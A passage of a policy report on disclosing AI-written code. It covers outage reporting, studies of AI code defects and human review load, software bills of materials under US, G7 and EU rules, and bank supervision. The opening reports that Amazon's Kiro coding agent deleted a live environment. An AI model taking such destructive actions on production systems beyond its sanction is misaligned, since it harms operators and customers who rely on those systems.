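A failure report could not have warned anyone about the first outage, but it might have helped with later ones. If Amazon had filed one in December, a regulator would have known about Kiro some two months before the Financial Times story and could have asked whether other parts of the company gave agents the same permissions. That probably would not have prevented the wiki incident. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, and those customers had the most to gain from a report. If they had learned in December that Kiro had deleted a live environment, they could have checked their own permissions that week. Of all the disclosures considered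 here, this one is the most likely to have changed a customer's decision.

Such a report might never have been written, though, because the proposal by Strauss and colleagues covers only major outages, and Amazon says nobody enquired about this one. A threshold based on harm would exclude small failures like the Kiro incident, even when they reveal a weakness that could do serious damage elsewhere. A regulator could set a lower threshold for failures in which an agent acted on a live system, but it would then have to read many more reports.

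The form would also need to cover more than whether AI-written code had contributed, because Amazon could apparently have answered "no" to that question for both the Kiro incident and the March outages. A better form would have separate questions about whether AI wrote any of the code involved, whether an agent acted on the live system and with whose permission, and whether anyone relied on an AI's advice. Firms would also need to update their answers later, because Amazon's first explanation in March was only that a code deployment had gone wrong. Given what happened to the briefing note, a regulator might want to see earlier drafts too, but engineers who expected that would probably write more guardedly.

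Companies already comment on AI's role in outages when they choose to. After Outlook and Teams failed for 24 hours in November 2026, Microsoft insisted that AI was not the cause, according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. In July 2026, an AWS fault showed some customers estimated bills in the quadrillions of dollars. AWS gave the root cause as "a configuration change in our bill computation system", according to The Stack. That explanation leaves open whether an engineer made the change alone, an agent made it, or an engineer made it on an agent's advice. A compulsory question about AI would require companies to say which, even when the answer is unwelcome.

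## Whether AI-written code fails more often

Amazon's outages can't show whether AI-written code fails more often than human-written code, because neither dispute involved a confirmed fault in AI-written code. Much of the case for disclosing authorship depends on the answer. The evidence so far suggests that AI-written code has more security flaws than human-written code in some programming languages, and about as many defects overall. But companies are merging far more code, and people are reading less of it, which may matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

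### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The anonymous company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, and many of its repositories were new, so it probably gained more from AI than most companies would.

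He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among the developer's colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They did this because early adopters were already far more productive, so a direct comparison of users and non-users would have been misleading. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started at different times. It relies on the assumption that both groups' output would have moved in parallel if nobody had started using AI.

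The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Individual developers' use of AI explains an increase of roughly 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from better models or another company-wide change. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

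Code quality did not visibly collapse. The study's main evidence is the number of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, which fell slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests. But He and colleagues did not match each revert to the change it undid, so they cannot say what share of AI-written changes developers later reverted.

In the same study, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after their AI-labelled pull request merged than in the week after an unlabelled one. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This measure misses fixes by colleagues and doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files.

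A result that is harder to dismiss comes from He and colleagues, who estimate that at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was opening 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The new code may have had more bugs, or agents may have helped developers clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers couldn't tell because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

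### What a revert rate misses

A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. Developers often correct a faulty change by writing another one instead, especially once other work depends on the first. Badly organised code may run for years while making every later change slower and riskier. A security hole can stay hidden for years because the program behaves normally until somebody attacks it. An outage like Amazon's Kiro incident may not involve a merged change.

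Incident counts would be more informative than revert rates, but their publishers often have something to sell. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites data from another vendor, Faros AI, showing a 243% rise in incidents per pull request among 22,000 developers. Both companies stand to gain if engineering managers worry about AI-written code, and the figure doesn't show that AI-written code caused the incidents. Still, it makes a flat revert rate less reassuring.

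### Less reading of more code

Reverts also depend on people looking at the code, and at the company in the study, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

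The human review that remained was less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment.

AI-labelled pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month. So a regulator who knew which changes AI wrote would still not have known which ones no human had reviewed.

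Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI traces appeared.

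*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, 79% of whom used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not show that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the code to be reviewed. Developers may be trying AI review because they already have too much to review.

### Testing agents on known vulnerabilities

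Researchers test directly for security flaws because these stay hidden in ordinary use. Well before coding agents existed, a 2021 study found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-sensitive settings were vulnerable. Newer tests use coding agents on much larger tasks.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages to create 450 coding tasks. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the affected code from the project and asked an agent to write it again, at three scales: a function, a whole file and a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. One hidden set of tests checks that the features work, and another attacks the running program to see whether the flaw is back.

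Six leading models wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best on this second measure. The models did comparatively well on memory errors, which can usually be prevented by adding a check beside the affected line. They almost never stopped a program from revealing information it should withhold. Wu and colleagues think this is because the defence depends on a policy that the instructions leave out, such as who may see which data.

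In one task, the agent had to write a tool that imports an archive of files. The model Kimi-K3 wrote the tool and 33 checks of its own. The tool passed all 14 functional tests, and a developer who tried it would have seen nothing wrong. But it read the files with a default setting that lets an uploaded file determine which objects the program creates, and it failed all four security tests.

The security of AI-written code depends a lot on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's barely improved. A label naming GPT-5.6-Sol as a component's author would not show whether the developer had included such a sentence.

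It would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. Every task comes from a place where the original code had a flaw, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. The original code fails the security tests on all 450 tasks, because that is how they chose them. A test made entirely of known failures in existing software can't show that agents do worse than people. It also partly measures memory, since Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the published code word for word, flaw included. (Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests and then finished in the middle of the six.)

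*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 186 Python tasks built from features that a programmer had first written insecurely. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, wrote working code for 57% of them and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, even with a general reminder about security. Telling it which type of weakness to avoid raised the second figure only to 15.1%. These tests are good evidence that working code can be unsafe and that a firm should not rely on functional tests alone, but they don't show whether the firm would have been safer with human programmers.

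### A comparison with human code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compare AI-written code with human-written code in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* They collected functions from open-source projects and had AI models write their own version of each from the description its programmer had attached. They then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on all 787,562 sets of human and AI versions.

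The results depended heavily on the programming language. In Java, Semgrep flagged 3.0% of the human functions and between 6.1% and 19.6% of the AI ones, depending on the model. The gap was much smaller in Python, where it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and between 5.7% and 8.0% of the AI ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings than the code from any of the models, mostly because people made more of the memory errors that are common in C.

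Those models are now old, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the harder functions.

| Language | Human functions with a security finding | Claude Opus 4.8 functions with a security finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| All three | 22.7% | 30.2% |

Claude's functions were about a third more likely than human-written ones to have a security finding, although the difference was clearly significant only in Python. The counts of other defects were nearly equal, at 933 in Claude's code and 947 in the human code.

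The comparison is probably a little unfair to Claude. Improta and colleagues picked these functions because earlier AI models had done poorly on them. The human versions also came from public projects, whose maintainers may have spent years correcting them, while Claude had one attempt. On the other hand, Semgrep looks for risky patterns in a program's text and doesn't test the program by attacking it, so it would probably miss many of the unstated-policy flaws on which agents did worst in Wu and colleagues' test.

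A supervisor could reasonably treat unreviewed AI-written Python as somewhat more likely to contain a security flaw, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI-written code is worse.

### AI-written commits in public projects

Laboratory tests don't show what happens after code enters a real project. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits in 6,299 public repositories whose history showed that an AI tool had been used, for example by listing it as a co-author. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and after each commit to find the problems it had added.

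About 9% of the commits that Liu and colleagues studied added at least one problem, and 1.7% added a possible security problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were code smells, meaning code that works but is hard to maintain. Some of the rest were serious. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Of all the problems the study tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest versions of their projects.

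These figures have two weaknesses. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about one in seven of the reported problems were not real. More seriously, they have no comparable figures for human-written code. The traces they used to identify AI-written code are reliable, and all 99 commits they could check by hand did involve the AI tool in question. But developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so a commit without one may be AI-written too. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because they thought an unreliable one would be worse than none.

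Weaker traces can cause the opposite error, in which human-written code is counted as AI-written. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for coding agents in the fixes for published vulnerabilities, warns that a file of instructions for an agent does not prove that the agent wrote any particular line. Field studies of this kind therefore describe the problems in some AI-written code quite well, but they can't show whether people would have introduced fewer.

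AI tools also remove flaws. The commits in the study by Liu and colleagues fixed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. A second model might catch some of what the first one misses. In the test by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model, though writing secure code is not the same as spotting a flaw in another model's code.

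This makes a high AI share even harder to interpret. A hospital supplier that used AI agents only to find and repair old security holes would report a higher AI share, even though its software had become safer.

### Twice as many changes

Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a year and 2% of them cause a failure, so it has 20 failures. If AI lets it release 2,000 changes and the rate stays at 2%, it has 40. A study of failure rates would find no difference, but customers would experience twice as many failures. To get back to 20, the company would have to halve its failure rate to 1%.

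Something like this seems to have happened at the company He and colleagues studied. They estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, even though reverts became a smaller share of the work.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much authorship matters compared with volume. Suppose AI writes 90% of the changes and its code fails a third more often than human code. That figure is the gap in security findings between Claude Opus 4.8 and people, and it is a high estimate because the gap in other defects was close to zero. Separately, suppose a careful human review catches half of all faults, and the share of changes that get such a review falls from 39% to 21%, as the share with commented reviews did at the company in the study. This pessimistically assumes that automated review catches nothing.

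| Assumption | Failures from 1,000 changes | Failures from 2,000 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of changes fail | 20 | 40 |
| AI writes 90% of changes and fails a third more often | 26 | 52 |
| Careful human review falls from 39% to 21% of changes | 22 | 44 |

Under these assumptions, doubling the volume adds 20 failures, while moving most of the work to AI adds six. The numbers are invented, and AI-written code would look much worse if its failure rate were double the human one. But no study discussed here finds a gap that large in overall defects for a current model. The review row may also understate the danger, since a reviewer with twice the work may catch fewer than half the faults.

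So for a regular report to a supervisor, the volume of code changes and the capacity to review them look more useful than how much of the code AI wrote. Australia's financial supervisor has already found signs of strain in firms' change controls. Volume and review capacity are also easier to measure, because changes and reviewers can be counted without working out which code an AI wrote. He and colleagues got their figures from ordinary repository records.

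Volume also has problems as a measure. A company could bundle its work into fewer, larger changes, so a supervisor would also need the number of lines changed. Reviewers who knew that only reviews with comments counted would start adding empty comments such as "looks good". The number of changes may also rise for a good reason, such as a company catching up on overdue security fixes.

Knowing who wrote the code still helps the people who review it. If a provenance record shows that an agent wrote a piece of Python, a reviewer can check first for places where outside input could run as a command, a mistake that Claude Opus 4.8 made more often than people did. A supervisor of a bank's payments software would learn more from how many changes the bank released last quarter, how many people were available to review them and how many changes no person had read. If changes had tripled while the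 number of reviewers had grown by half, the supervisor would have good reason to ask how the bank was keeping up, even if the bank didn't know how much of the code AI wrote.

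## Software bills of materials in the United States and Europe

Many software makers already list what is in their products in a software bill of materials (SBOM), so they could label AI-written components without creating a new document. Neither American guidance nor European law currently calls for an SBOM to record whether AI wrote a component. In January 2026, the US government dropped a related requirement for its suppliers.

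### How a buyer uses an SBOM

According to *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), joint guidance led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an SBOM lists the components of a piece of software, including any components nested inside others. A component may come from the firm itself (first-party) or from somebody else, often an open-source project (third-party).

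An SBOM is most useful when somebody finds a flaw in a component that thousands of products share. The best-known case is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source library that Java programs use to keep logs. Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili (2026) report in *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* that when the flaw became public in December 2021, Log4j was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Many developers had never chosen Log4j but had used another component that included it. A hospital with SBOMs could search them for Log4j, rather than having to ask each supplier whether its products were affected and wait for an answer. CISA says that if a complete SBOM doesn't list the component, the buyer should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect that product.

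A product that contains a faulty component may not be at risk, because it may never use the faulty part. Suppliers can report whether a product is affected in a separate notice called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, or VEX. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, lists the four possible statuses as not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation.

### Where an AI-written function goes

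Suppose an invented firm, Calder Payments, sells banks an application whose main component, payment-router, decides where each payment goes. Payment-router handles messages with another company's component, queue-client, which contains Log4j. This is how Calder might fill in the eight fields that CISA's guidance sets for each component.

| Field | Calder's own component | Log4j |
| --- | --- | --- |
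| Name | payment-router | log4j-core |
| Version | 4.2.0 | 2.14.1 |
| Producer | Calder Payments | Apache Software Foundation |
| Identifiers | Calder's internal product code | A standard package identifier |
| Licence | Proprietary | Apache 2.0 |
| Dependency relationship | Includes queue-client | Included in queue-client |
| Hash value | Fingerprint of the compiled component | Fingerprint of the library file |
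| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |

A bank that hears about Log4Shell can search this list, find version 2.14.1 and call Calder the same morning.

Suppose Calder asks a coding agent to rewrite the function that checks whether a payment exceeds the customer's daily limit, and releases the result as version 4.2.1. The bank receives a new SBOM in which payment-router has a new version number and a new hash, a short string computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. Both would also have changed if an employee had rewritten the function or corrected a spelling mistake in an error message. The SBOM doesn't list the function separately, because CISA treats a first-party component as an independent unit that a firm can track, and a function is only part of one. So the bank can tell that payment-router changed, but not that an agent rewrote the daily-limit check, which limits how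 much a fraudster can take from an account in a day.

Calder could split payment-router into smaller components and give the limit check its own entry. The bank would then know which part had changed, but the entry would still name Calder as the producer.

An agent's work does show up in an SBOM when the agent adds a third-party component. This weakens the argument that a mandate would help supervisors find malicious packages whose names coding tools had invented. Trent observes that such a package appears in the SBOM once an agent has installed it, provided the firm's tools capture what went into the finished program. A supervisor with SBOMs from forty banks could then search for the package by name without knowing which banks used AI. Knowing which coding tool each bank used would help only before anybody had identified the malicious package.

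### The American attestation duty and its repeal

Executive Order 14028, which led to the American definition of critical software, also made SBOMs part of federal policy. In practice, the government never mandated them for software sold to federal agencies, though Zhang and colleagues describe the order as doing so. Memorandum M-22-18, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in September 2022, let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

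M-22-18 did require agencies to obtain an attestation from the producer before using certain third-party software. In it, the producer formally stated that it followed NIST's guidance on secure development. If a producer couldn't provide one, the agency had to ask OMB for more time if it wanted to keep using the product. In March 2024 OMB and CISA released a common form for all agencies. The attestation concerned the producer's development practices, so a firm whose AI agents wrote 90% of its code could in principle have signed the same form as a firm that used no AI.

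On 23 January 2026, OMB's director issued memorandum M-26-05, which rescinded the duty. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the earlier processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they had put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the attestation form, and may require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. For cloud software, such a contract should ask for the SBOM of the live system.

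The two-page memorandum contains no evidence that the attestations had failed and no estimate of their cost. But defenders of the old rule would also struggle to show that it had worked, since a signed form shows only what a firm was willing to state about its software's security.

The repeal makes it easier for a single agency to ask suppliers about AI-written code, because M-26-05 lets each agency set its own contract terms. A government-wide requirement to count AI-written lines seems unlikely from an administration that found a general statement about secure development too burdensome. If agencies write their own questions, a supplier to twenty of them could have to answer twenty versions.

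### The 2026 minimum elements

CISA and 17 partner organisations, including the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Germany, Japan and India, published their guidance on 29 July 2026. It creates no legal requirement, but it tells buyers what to ask for. TechInformed reports that it raises the minimum number of data fields from seven in the 2021 version to 17.

Only three of the ten new fields describe components: the hash value, the hash algorithm and the licence. The other seven describe the SBOM itself, including who signed it, which version it is and at what stage of development it was generated. None of the 17 fields records whether AI wrote the code. The "SBOM Tool Name" field is for the program that produced the SBOM, not for coding tools such as Claude or Copilot.

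The Component Producer field should name Calder even if Claude wrote every line of payment-router, because Calder decides what the component is, numbers its versions and repairs it. CISA defines a producer as an entity that "creates, defines, and identifies components". A coding agent does create code, but CISA wants only one organisation named for each component, partly so that buyers know whom to contact about a security concern. If Calder entered "Anthropic", a bank with such a concern would contact a company that knows nothing about payment-router.

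CISA's rule about missing information would be worth copying in any disclosure of AI-written code. When an SBOM lacks required information, its author should state whether that information is unknown or withheld. Buyers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data, and they should have a way to ask about redacted security information.

When asked how much of their code AI wrote, firms would often have to answer "unknown." Suppose payment-router has 12,000 lines. Calder's records show that AI wrote 3,600 and people wrote 1,400, but the other 7,000 date from before Calder kept such records. The AI share could be from 30% to 88%. If the form accepts only one number, Calder will probably report 30%, and the bank will assume that people wrote the rest.

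CISA's guidance also does not cover how to check that an SBOM is accurate and complete. A digital signature lets the bank confirm that Calder issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, and the hash lets it confirm that it received the file the entry describes. Software can do both checks automatically, but neither shows that Calder listed everything. CISA says this calls for different measures of quality, and suggests tools that search the finished program for unlisted components. These tools work because known libraries leave recognisable traces in a program. AI-written code leaves no equally reliable trace, so the bank would have even less chance of catching a false statement about who wrote payment-router.

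### Copied code

Developers sometimes paste working code from another project into their own instead of importing the whole component. In a footnote, CISA says the copied code is effectively a dependency, and that the SBOM's author may list it as if it were a modified copy of the original project. Listing it is useful because a flaw in the original is probably in the copy too. But Calder can follow the advice only if its developers know where the code came from.

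Developers who use coding agents often won't know when an agent has copied code from a library. Trent describes an agent that takes a vulnerable function from an old library, rewords it and writes it directly into the program. The library never appears in the SBOM, and a scanner that looks for known code may miss the reworded version. Trent gives no figure for how often this happens. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 often copied published code, but it was working inside the project the code came from. Agents may copy less often when they write something new.

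The risk of copied code is a fairly good reason to label AI-written components. If Calder knew that an agent had written the limit check, it could compare that function with published code before release, and a bank that saw the label could ask whether Calder had done so. But people have been pasting code from websites for decades, so Calder would be safer running the comparison on all its new code, and then it wouldn't need the label to decide what to check.

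### The G7's SBOM for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", an inventory for products that contain AI. It does not cover how much of a product's code AI wrote. Its entries fall into seven groups: the SBOM itself, the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. Like CISA's guidance, it is voluntary.

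None of these entries records whether AI wrote the system's code. If Calder sold a fraud detector built around a machine-learning model, its SBOM for AI would name the model, its producer and the data used to train it. If a coding agent had written all of payment-router, but the finished program contained no model, the G7 guidance would add nothing to an ordinary SBOM.

The working group does ask about AI's role in creating datasets. If a dataset is synthetic, meaning artificially generated, the developer should record the method used to create it. The group doesn't list a similar entry for source code among the ideas it considered for the future. It discussed recording how much autonomy an AI system has, but decided against a separate entry for that.

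### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States by making SBOMs compulsory under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026), manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations, including the SBOM, will apply from 11 December 2027.

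The Act applies to products supplied on the EU market. It covers Calder's application, but apparently not a ledger that a bank builds and runs only for itself. The Act also excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. Much of the software whose failure would do the most harm is therefore outside its scope.

The manufacturer draws up the SBOM and keeps it with the product's technical documentation for at least ten years. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can see it with a reasoned request if it needs the SBOM to check compliance. Customers have no right to it, but a manufacturer that chooses to share it with users must tell them where to find it.

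The Act's minimum for an SBOM is also lower than CISA's. Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM should list every component at every level. Under the Act, it must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components that the product uses directly. Calder could meet the Act's minimum by listing queue-client and leaving out the Log4j inside it, the kind of hidden dependency that caused so much trouble in 2021. LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague considered the Act's SBOM checks already obsolete because of the heavy use of generative AI. That seems too strong, since AI-written programs still use many ordinary packages that an SBOM can list.

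Calder is responsible for payment-router under the Act, even if a contractor or a coding agent wrote it. The Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. These rules are close to what opponents of a disclosure mandate want, which is to hold firms accountable for the result and let them choose their own tools.

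Responsibility alone doesn't help a regulator spot a weakness that many firms share, but the Act also lets national authorities collect SBOMs from all the makers of a given type of product to see which components Europe depends on. The authorities can then pass on the results in anonymous, aggregated form. If the SBOMs also recorded which coding tools wrote each component, the authorities could study Europe's dependence on those tools in the same way.

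The Commission might be able to add such a field without a new law, because the Act lets it specify the "format and elements" of the SBOM. But the Act defines an SBOM as a record of components and their supply chain relationships. A manufacturer could argue that who wrote the code is neither a component nor a supply chain relationship, and that argument might succeed.

The reporting duty that began in September is the closest current rule to the failure report described earlier, though it covers security incidents rather than outages in general. A manufacturer has 24 hours to warn the authorities of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or of a severe security incident, and 72 hours to provide more detail. Its final report on a severe incident must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. A manufacturer could mention AI-written code there but does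 not have to.

### How accurate SBOMs are

Researchers who have tested SBOMs mostly find them incomplete. Zhang and colleagues summarise several of these studies. In 186 open-source projects, Nocera and colleagues found that only 7% of the SBOM files contained all the fields the 2021 guidance called for. Torres-Arias and colleagues ran four SBOM tools on 1,000 packaged programs, and all four gave little or no information about suppliers. A 2023 study that TechInformed describes ran six tools on 26 Java projects and found that the tools could list different components for the same project.

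An AI label is most like a software licence, because a person usually has to declare either one, whereas a tool can often detect a component. Scarlato and colleagues checked more than 381,000 Python packages. Only 24% had a licence declaration that met the relevant standard, and 23% had no licence information. These gaps remain even though developers have had years to get used to declaring licences and have a legal reason to get them right.

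The SBOMs a bank would receive may be better than these studies suggest. The studies mostly cover open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers with no customer demanding an accurate list. CISA says SBOM data has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can now expect it to be accurate, but the agency offers no measurements.

There is even less evidence that SBOMs make anyone safer. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran vulnerability scanners on 1,151 SBOMs and rated more than 80% of the flaws detected as medium or high severity. This shows that SBOMs can help people find serious flaws, but not that anyone fixed them sooner. CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond to new flaws significantly faster than those without, but again gives no figure.

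### The objection of cost

CISA recommends a new SBOM for every version of a product. If Calder released new code ten times each working day, it would produce about 2,500 SBOMs a year. CISA warns that exchanging SBOMs as often as cloud software is updated may overwhelm both senders and recipients, and coding agents are likely to make updates more frequent.

The usual reply, that machines do nearly all the work, holds for components but less well for authorship. A program generates each component list, and the customer's software can fetch the latest one when it needs it, but a person may have to report what AI wrote. If an engineer spent two minutes on the question at each release, Calder would spend about 83 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks, which a payments company could manage. Getting the answer right would be harder, since few engineers could say a month later which lines they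 had accepted from autocomplete. A rule that applied only to new code, and let firms take the answers from provenance records, would require much less work than one that made them investigate old code.

Vought's more serious complaint is that paperwork takes effort away from security. An ordinary SBOM justifies that effort because customers can act on it. A bank that finds a vulnerable version of Log4j in one can ask for a repair or switch off the affected system. A bank that learns that AI wrote 30% of payment-router has no obvious next step. It might ask how Calder reviewed the code, but it could ask that without knowing the percentage.

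### The objection that SBOMs help attackers

A criminal could also use a list of components and their versions to look up the known flaws in each one. To limit access, CISA lets firms keep SBOMs from unauthorised people, as long as the restrictions don't stop authorised people from sharing them or loading them into trusted security tools. For the same reason, the EU doesn't require firms to publish them.

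Attackers can also learn much of this without an SBOM. Zhang and colleagues describe several research tools that identify the libraries inside a compiled program by comparing it with known software, without needing the source code. If an attacker can work out that payment-router contains Log4j, withholding the SBOM mainly keeps that information from the bank.

That reply is weaker for AI-written code. An attacker who examines a compiled program can't easily tell which model wrote it. A label naming the model and version would therefore give attackers new and possibly useful information, because models have characteristic weaknesses, such as the one Improta and colleagues found in how Claude Opus 4.8's code handles outside input. An attacker who knew that Claude had written a component could try that weakness first. The risk would shrink if nearly every firm used the same few models, since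 attackers would then guess correctly without a label. For now, the risk is a good reason to give detailed labels to regulators and selected customers in confidence instead of publishing them.

A regulator that collected the labels from every bank would create another valuable target for attackers. It could reduce the risk by requesting records only when it needed them, as the European authorities do with SBOMs.

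### Adding a field to SPDX and CycloneDX

Nearly all SBOMs use one of two formats. SPDX appeared in 2011 and gave developers a standard way to describe software packages and their licences. CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation released in 2018, was designed for finding security flaws. CISA tells buyers to accept any widely used format, so both would need an authorship field with the same meaning. Otherwise, converting a file from one format to the other could erase the information.

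The formats' maintainers have added new kinds of information before. CycloneDX added fields for AI models and data in June 2023, and SPDX later did the same. IBM proposed fields for cryptography in December 2022, and OWASP published its official guide about 16 months later, in April 2024. An authorship field could plausibly take a year or two if enough large buyers or a regulator asked for it.

Agreeing on what the field means would probably take longer than adding it. The maintainers would have to choose a counting method, which would leave room for manipulation, and decide whether the entry should name the model and state who reviewed the code. For payment-router, a useful entry would separately list the 3,600 AI-written lines, the 1,400 human-written lines and the 7,000 lines of unknown origin, so that the bank could see how much Calder didn't know.

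SBOM tools would also have to work differently. Trent advises firms to generate the SBOM from the finished program, because that shows which components went into it. But a finished program contains no record of who wrote each line. Calder would have to take that information from its commit history before building the program, then attach it to the SBOM. This would work only if its developers and agents had labelled their commits reliably, as some open-source projects now require.

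A regulator could get part of the benefit without changing either format. CISA already allows firms to identify a component by its commit, so Calder could add to payment-router's entry the identifier of the commit that version 4.2.1 was built from. The bank couldn't do much with the identifier, because it has no access to Calder's repository. But an inspector with access could go from the SBOM to the history of the limit check and read whatever Calder had recorded about who wrote and reviewed it.

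## What bank supervisors ask about AI-written code

Bank supervisors, the officials who check whether individual banks operate safely, can ask for change histories, logs and contracts that a bank's customers never see, and they normally keep what they learn private. Confidential disclosure of AI-written code should therefore be easier to introduce in banking than almost anywhere else, and it would cover a lot of code. *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding* (Bulda and Degtiarenko, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance called software engineering "the financial industry's most mature AI application".

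No bank supervisor in Australia, the EU, Britain or the United States is known to ask banks what share of their code AI writes. They ask about testing, approval, suppliers and the causes of outages. Some of the answers could show that AI wrote a piece of code, though most of the questions aren't meant to find that out.

### Australia's review of large institutions

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how some of the largest were using AI. APRA (2026) published the results on 30 April in a letter to every firm it regulates.

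APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining firms' change and release controls, the steps a firm uses to approve a change and put it into live use. This fits what He and colleagues saw at the software company they studied, where the number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers. But APRA gave no figures, including how many firms had strained controls, and did not report whether any of them had released a faulty change as a result.

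APRA also found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, particularly agents and AI-assisted coding. These teams often checked the AI after the firm had started using it. This complicates proposals for banks to disclose the share of their code that AI writes, because a bank's own auditors would be the obvious people to confirm the figure before it went to the supervisor.

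In the letter, APRA says it expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and what they use them for, and to carry out "robust security testing" across AI-generated code, software components and libraries. It also expects them to map their AI supply chain, including their suppliers' own suppliers. APRA does not ask how much of a firm's code AI wrote. A bank's inventory could show that the payments team uses a particular coding agent, but not how much of the payments code the agent wrote.

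To test AI-generated code, a bank must either know which code AI generated or test all of its code. Testing everything is probably simpler and would also catch people's mistakes, so a bank could meet this expectation without labelling the AI-generated code.

In a media release about the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". But it considers that its existing standards already cover AI, and it warned that it would take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to control the risks.

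### One change to a payment system under DORA

The EU's rules are much more detailed. DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out how they must manage their technology, including how they develop and change software.

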